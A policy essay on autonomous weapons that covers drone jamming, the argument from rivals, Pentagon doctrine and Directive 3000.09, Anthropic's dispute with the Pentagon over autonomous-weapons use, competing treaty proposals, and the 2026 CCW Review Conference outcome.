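Jamming provides a better argument for autonomy in attack. In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, SIPRI researcher Blanchard explains that a weapon without an operator can work where the signal is lost or where the danger to soldiers is too great. Such weapons, he adds, may also help an army short of frontline troops. Semafor reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control.

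Terminal guidance is one way around jamming. Both sides in Ukraine also fly drones that receive the operator's commands through a thin trailing fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers can't affect. But cables snag and limit a drone's range. Neither method is enough for a drone that has to cross 100 kilometres of jammed territory and find a new target when it arrives.

Full autonomy would let the army make an attack there that it otherwise couldn't. If the drone is looking for tanks in empty fields, the attack could be valuable and fairly safe for civilians. In a city, the same drone would have to tell fighters from everyone else, the task at which machines are least reliable.

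### Does the slower army lose?

Ukraine's experience is the best available evidence on the third premise. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, cites an estimate that drones cause about 70 percent of Russian casualties. Since full autonomy still seems rare, people presumably chose most of those targets. Keeping humans in the loop clearly hasn't made Ukraine's drones useless. But Russia also seems to keep people in the loop for most attacks, so we can't learn from this war how Ukraine would do against an enemy that had fully delegated attacks to machines.

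A faster army can also waste more of its attacks. Suppose one army strikes 100 targets an hour without review, and 30 of them turn out to be decoys or wrecks. Its enemy reviews each target and strikes only 80 an hour, of which 4 are decoys or wrecks. The slower army hits 76 real targets an hour and the faster one hits 70. If review cut the slower army to 50 attacks an hour with the same error rate, it would hit only about 47 real targets. The third premise therefore depends on how many mistakes review prevents and how much it slows the army down, and neither figure is public for a real war.

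The fourth premise is false as it stands. A state may not shoot prisoners of war because its enemy does, and the Geneva Conventions forbid reprisals against them. The Nuremberg judges in the Hostages Trial held that armies must obey the law even if it means losing a war.

A defender of the argument can say instead that a state may use any *lawful* weapon it needs. This is much more reasonable, but it requires showing that the weapon is lawful, just as the argument from cost does. A rival's success with a weapon is evidence that it works, but not that using it is right.

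Necessity is still a much stronger reason than saving money. If Ukraine loses a town, the people there may die or live under occupation. That could justify accepting more risk in a lawful attack, or using a weapon that a country at peace would do better to keep in storage.

### Accidents between machines

Opponents of the argument fear that machines on both sides could start a fight that neither government wants. Suppose armed drones from two hostile navies meet 40 times a day, and once in every 10,000 meetings the software mistakes a turn for an attack. If the drones fire immediately, they will start a fight about once every 250 days. If an officer has a minute to look first and catches nine mistakes out of ten, that falls to about once every seven years. And if the other navy's drones automatically fire back, a single mistake could become a battle before either government hears about it.

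An officer can also decide not to believe a machine. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that five American missiles were approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five, and reported the warning as a false alarm. He was right, though he couldn't be sure at the time. The crew of the USS Vincennes were wrong to overrule their ship's system, so a person isn't always the safer judge. But a delay gives both governments time to find out what has happened, and a person can choose not to fire back after the first shot.

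This objection applies mainly to armed states that are at peace. Russia and Ukraine already fire at each other every day, so one mistaken drone attack between them won't start a war. The danger is greatest between nuclear powers, because even a small clash between them could lead to something much worse.

### What control is worth to an army

Human control also has military value, because it can stop a weapon from attacking its own side. Semafor reports that a senior American special operations officer urged troops to make sure AI uses violence "only where we intend it".

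The United States depends on other countries for bases and permission to fly over their territory, and Senator Ruben Gallego warned in his June letter to Hegseth that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians there. For example, if an American drone attacks anything that transmits a certain radar signal, an enemy agent could put a transmitter costing a few hundred dollars behind a school in a friendly country. After the drone dived at it, that country's government might close the American airfield, and the enemy would have removed a base that it couldn't have destroyed with a missile.

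Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this danger, and he offered no evidence that anyone had tried it. But the danger comes from a weakness in machines that armies already exploit with decoys. The usual remedies are to test weapons against deception, confine them to a set area and make sure someone can stop them. He said Directive 3000.09 already requires all three, so relaxing it to move faster would also weaken the Pentagon's own protection.

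Commanders also need to be able to change their minds. If a ceasefire begins at midnight, an army can't recall a drone that left at 11.30 without a working link, and the drone may attack a retreating column at 12.15.

### Limits that rivals could share

If both sides would be worse off when both delegate to AI, they have a reason to agree on limits. Reuters reports that security experts from the United States and China have called for guardrails on military AI, including in nuclear weapons. Experts don't decide policy, but their agreement suggests the two countries share at least some interests here.

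Inspectors can't count autonomous weapons the way they count tanks, because an army can make a piloted drone autonomous by loading new software. A state that kept an agreement not to use such weapons might not find out that its enemy had cheated until the first week of a war.

Some limits would be easier to check. If every drone that might attack people had to carry a working link to an operator, investigators could look for an antenna in the wreckage, as they apparently did in Zaporizhzhia. This would catch only the most obvious violations, since a drone with an antenna can still choose its own target. Rival governments could also agree to keep autonomous weapons away from each other's nuclear forces, or set up a direct line for reporting a drone that has gone astray. Each side could tell fairly quickly whether the other was keeping these agreements.

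### What American officials have decided

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but didn't publish it. Bloomberg described the contents in a June report that NDTV carried. The doctrine describes current practice as human in the loop, meaning a person initiates each action. It envisions a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which puts the person on the loop, and adds that future war "may require" completely autonomous systems. It acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide any.

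A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't autonomously select or strike targets. This is compatible with the doctrine, because the official was describing the present and the doctrine is about the future. The official didn't explain which decisions count as critical.

His assurance went beyond what the rules require. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that Directive 3000.09 didn't require a human in the loop. The 2023 edition doesn't require one either, so the Pentagon could field a fully autonomous weapon under its own policy if senior officials approved it.

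In his June memorandum, Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the new version every year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described the deadline as early September, and 90 days from 5 June was 3 September. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a revision since then, though it may have issued one privately, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The latest public edition is still the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

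In his instructions for the update, Trump told agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers" to rapid deployment, but he also required military AI to be reliable and controllable. He defined controllability as the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system and take corrective action". On any natural reading of that definition, a drone that has flown out of radio range is not controllable, because nobody can monitor or correct it. If the Pentagon takes the definition seriously, it will have to keep a link to such weapons or explain why an exception is justified.

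The existing directive allows for emergencies. Breaking Defense reported in 2023 that the deputy defence secretary may waive one or both of the required senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need." If a rival suddenly fielded a weapon that American forces could counter only with an autonomous one, the Pentagon wouldn't have to rewrite its policy before responding.

Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. According to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the command is supposed to speed up the use of autonomous and robotic systems across all the services. The Pentagon wants to establish it by 1 October 2027 but first needs legislation from Congress.

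The preparatory team is called Project Agincourt, after the English victory of 1415. Hegseth compared cheap drones with the longbow, much as The Conversation's article did in 2014. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) notes that France went on to win the Hundred Years' War. In its memo of 30 November, the team promises a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and gives the command's mission as building "cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange". This wording commits the command to cheap uncrewed weapons but doesn't specify whether people will choose their targets.

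### Britain's review

Semafor reported in June 2026 that British defence officials were considering dropping the requirement that humans always choose targets, and that other NATO countries were debating similar changes. Semafor did not say that Britain had made a decision.

Britain's current wording leaves room for such a change. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives the British standard as "appropriate human oversight", from a military publication of November 2024. The Ministry of Defence's wider framework refers to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". A supervisor could oversee a weapon that chose its own targets, so "appropriate human oversight" could remain the standard after the review. Such a weapon would be much harder to reconcile with "meaningful human control" unless the supervisor had enough time and information to stop a bad attack.

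### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic supplied AI models to the Pentagon but refused to let it use them in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. When talks broke down in February 2026, Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

According to Bloomberg's summary, the company argues that AI isn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. Better models could make the first claim false, but the second could remain true even of a perfect machine.

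The government's case is mainly about authority. In his memorandum, Trump emphasised an unbroken chain of command from elected leaders to the troops. On this view, elected leaders should decide which lawful weapons soldiers use, and a company that answers to its owners shouldn't overrule that decision. He also insisted that no company should be able to disable a system or block its use while troops depend on it.

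Nobody would want a supplier to switch off a missile-defence program during an attack because it disliked the war. But refusing in advance to sell a product for a certain use is different. If a parachute maker refuses to supply its parachutes for loads they can't carry, the air force has to buy stronger ones, but it still makes its own military decisions. A contract could give the military permanent control of the software it buys and still list the uses for which the company won't supply it.

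In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures against Anthropic, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

Trump's memorandum then extended the government's position to other suppliers. He told agencies to end contracts with companies that "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with his policy, though agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), interprets this to cover companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. That is plausible, but the wording seems to require repeated conduct, not just a wish. Later in June, Bloomberg still described Anthropic as a provider of AI tools to the Pentagon's classified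 networks.

The dispute may matter less for its effect on drones than for the precedent it sets. A small program that recognises tanks doesn't need a large language model, and the Pentagon can buy one from somebody else. An unreliable model would still endanger the soldiers fighting beside it, even if supporters of the argument from rivals are right that Chinese and Russian suppliers are unlikely to refuse their own governments.

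### Three sets of rules for one drone

Governments and campaigners have proposed three main approaches: a ban, a mixture of bans and restrictions, and reliance on existing law. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which he considers "politically unacceptable" and "morally repugnant".

According to Anews, a Turkish broadcaster, the ICRC wants a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrict the rest. Despite its name, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots takes a similar position. Its *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) calls for a ban on anti-personnel systems and for rules that ensure meaningful human control.

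The United States and Russia have resisted new binding rules. In 2023, the Harvard International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* also listed Israel, China, India, Britain and several others as consistent opponents of negotiating a treaty. Those who favor relying on existing law argue that it already covers every weapon and that states which ignore it would probably ignore a treaty too. Blanchard notes that states agreed in 2019 that the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons and that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them.

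To compare the approaches, take the drone that flies to a square on the map and attacks what it finds there. It has no radio link and searches for an hour. Suppose its commander can give it one of three orders, and that the ban covers every lethal weapon that attacks without human control.

| Order | Ban | ICRC's scheme | Existing law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack tanks in empty fields | Forbidden | Allowed, with limits on area and time | Allowed |
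| Attack any vehicle | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed only if the commander has good reason to think all the vehicles are military |
| Attack anyone carrying a rifle | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed only if the drone can spare civilians, the wounded and people who surrender |

Existing law is stricter than it may look. A commander who gave the second order on a road full of refugees would break it. But the attacking state judges for itself whether the legal conditions hold, usually in secret, and outsiders learn of a mistake only after people have died. A specific rule against the second order would be easier to teach to a lieutenant and much easier to enforce.

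A full ban would remove that uncertainty, but it would also forbid the first order, which puts civilians in little danger and allows an attack that an outnumbered army might badly need. The best argument for banning the whole class is that once a state owns thousands of these drones, it can change the first order into the third with a software update.

Under the ICRC's scheme, a machine may not select a soldier as a target, but it may select a tank with three soldiers inside. This is awkward, because the soldiers die either way. The distinction makes more sense as a practical rule than as a claim about dignity, because a machine can recognise a tank more reliably than it can recognise a fighter, and a civilian is unlikely to be driving one. The scheme also needs to define "unpredictable". A reasonable test would be whether the commander can say before launch what the weapon will attack, where,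 and for how long.

Even so, the two-part scheme fits the evidence best. The argument from rivals is strongest for shooting down missiles and attacking tanks behind heavy jamming, and the scheme could allow both. It would forbid attacks in which a machine has to work out who is a fighter. In those attacks, the need for speed is a weak justification and mistakes are most likely.

Governments could also start with something smaller than a treaty. Blanchard criticises the "ban or bust" framing and points out that some policymakers favour political declarations or guidance on how existing law applies. Others fear that a modest deal now would make a strong one harder to reach later. Whether it would probably depends on whether the modest deal includes a date for further talks.

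### What the public thinks

Most people oppose these weapons when pollsters ask about them in general terms. In an Ipsos survey of 28 countries at the end of 2020, about three in five respondents opposed their use and about one in five supported it. The survey predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so opinion may have changed since, particularly in countries where people feel threatened by Russia.

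The political scientist Michael Horowitz tested how rivals affect public support for autonomous weapons in two survey experiments in the United States, published in 2016 as *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate*. Americans became significantly more willing to develop the weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so. They also became much more willing to use them if this would protect American troops. The general opposition is therefore real but conditional. Voters who reject autonomous weapons may accept them after hearing that China has them, and many governments have an interest in telling voters that.

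### What Geneva decided

Supporters of a treaty had wide support among states going into the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026. Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument. In October, according to the ICRC, 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee. The resolution bound nobody, so governments could vote for it without committing to anything, but opinion among states leaned clearly towards a treaty.

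Any one of the CCW's 128 members can block an agreement. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a rulebook, but the proposal failed. Activists said Russia and the United States blocked stronger language, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* states outright that the two countries' opposition weakened the result.

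On 21 November the members agreed to spend two years developing an instrument. Government experts will recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol or something weaker. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding treaty was still open. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. Nakamitsu is right that this is more than another round of discussion, because the experts now have to produce an instrument. But the states that opposed a binding text in 2026 can oppose one again in 2028.

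Supporters have a way to start negotiations without consensus. According to Stop Killer Robots, Article 8 of the convention lets a majority of members, at least 65, have the UN secretary-general convene a negotiating conference open to all states. By August, 66 members had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. That would be just enough if all of them were also willing to go ahead over the objections of the United States and Russia.

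Governments could also negotiate outside the CCW, as they did to ban anti-personnel mines. But the only five countries that have since left the mine ban treaty all share a border with Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons would lose the same countries first, unless it left them enough ways to defend themselves.
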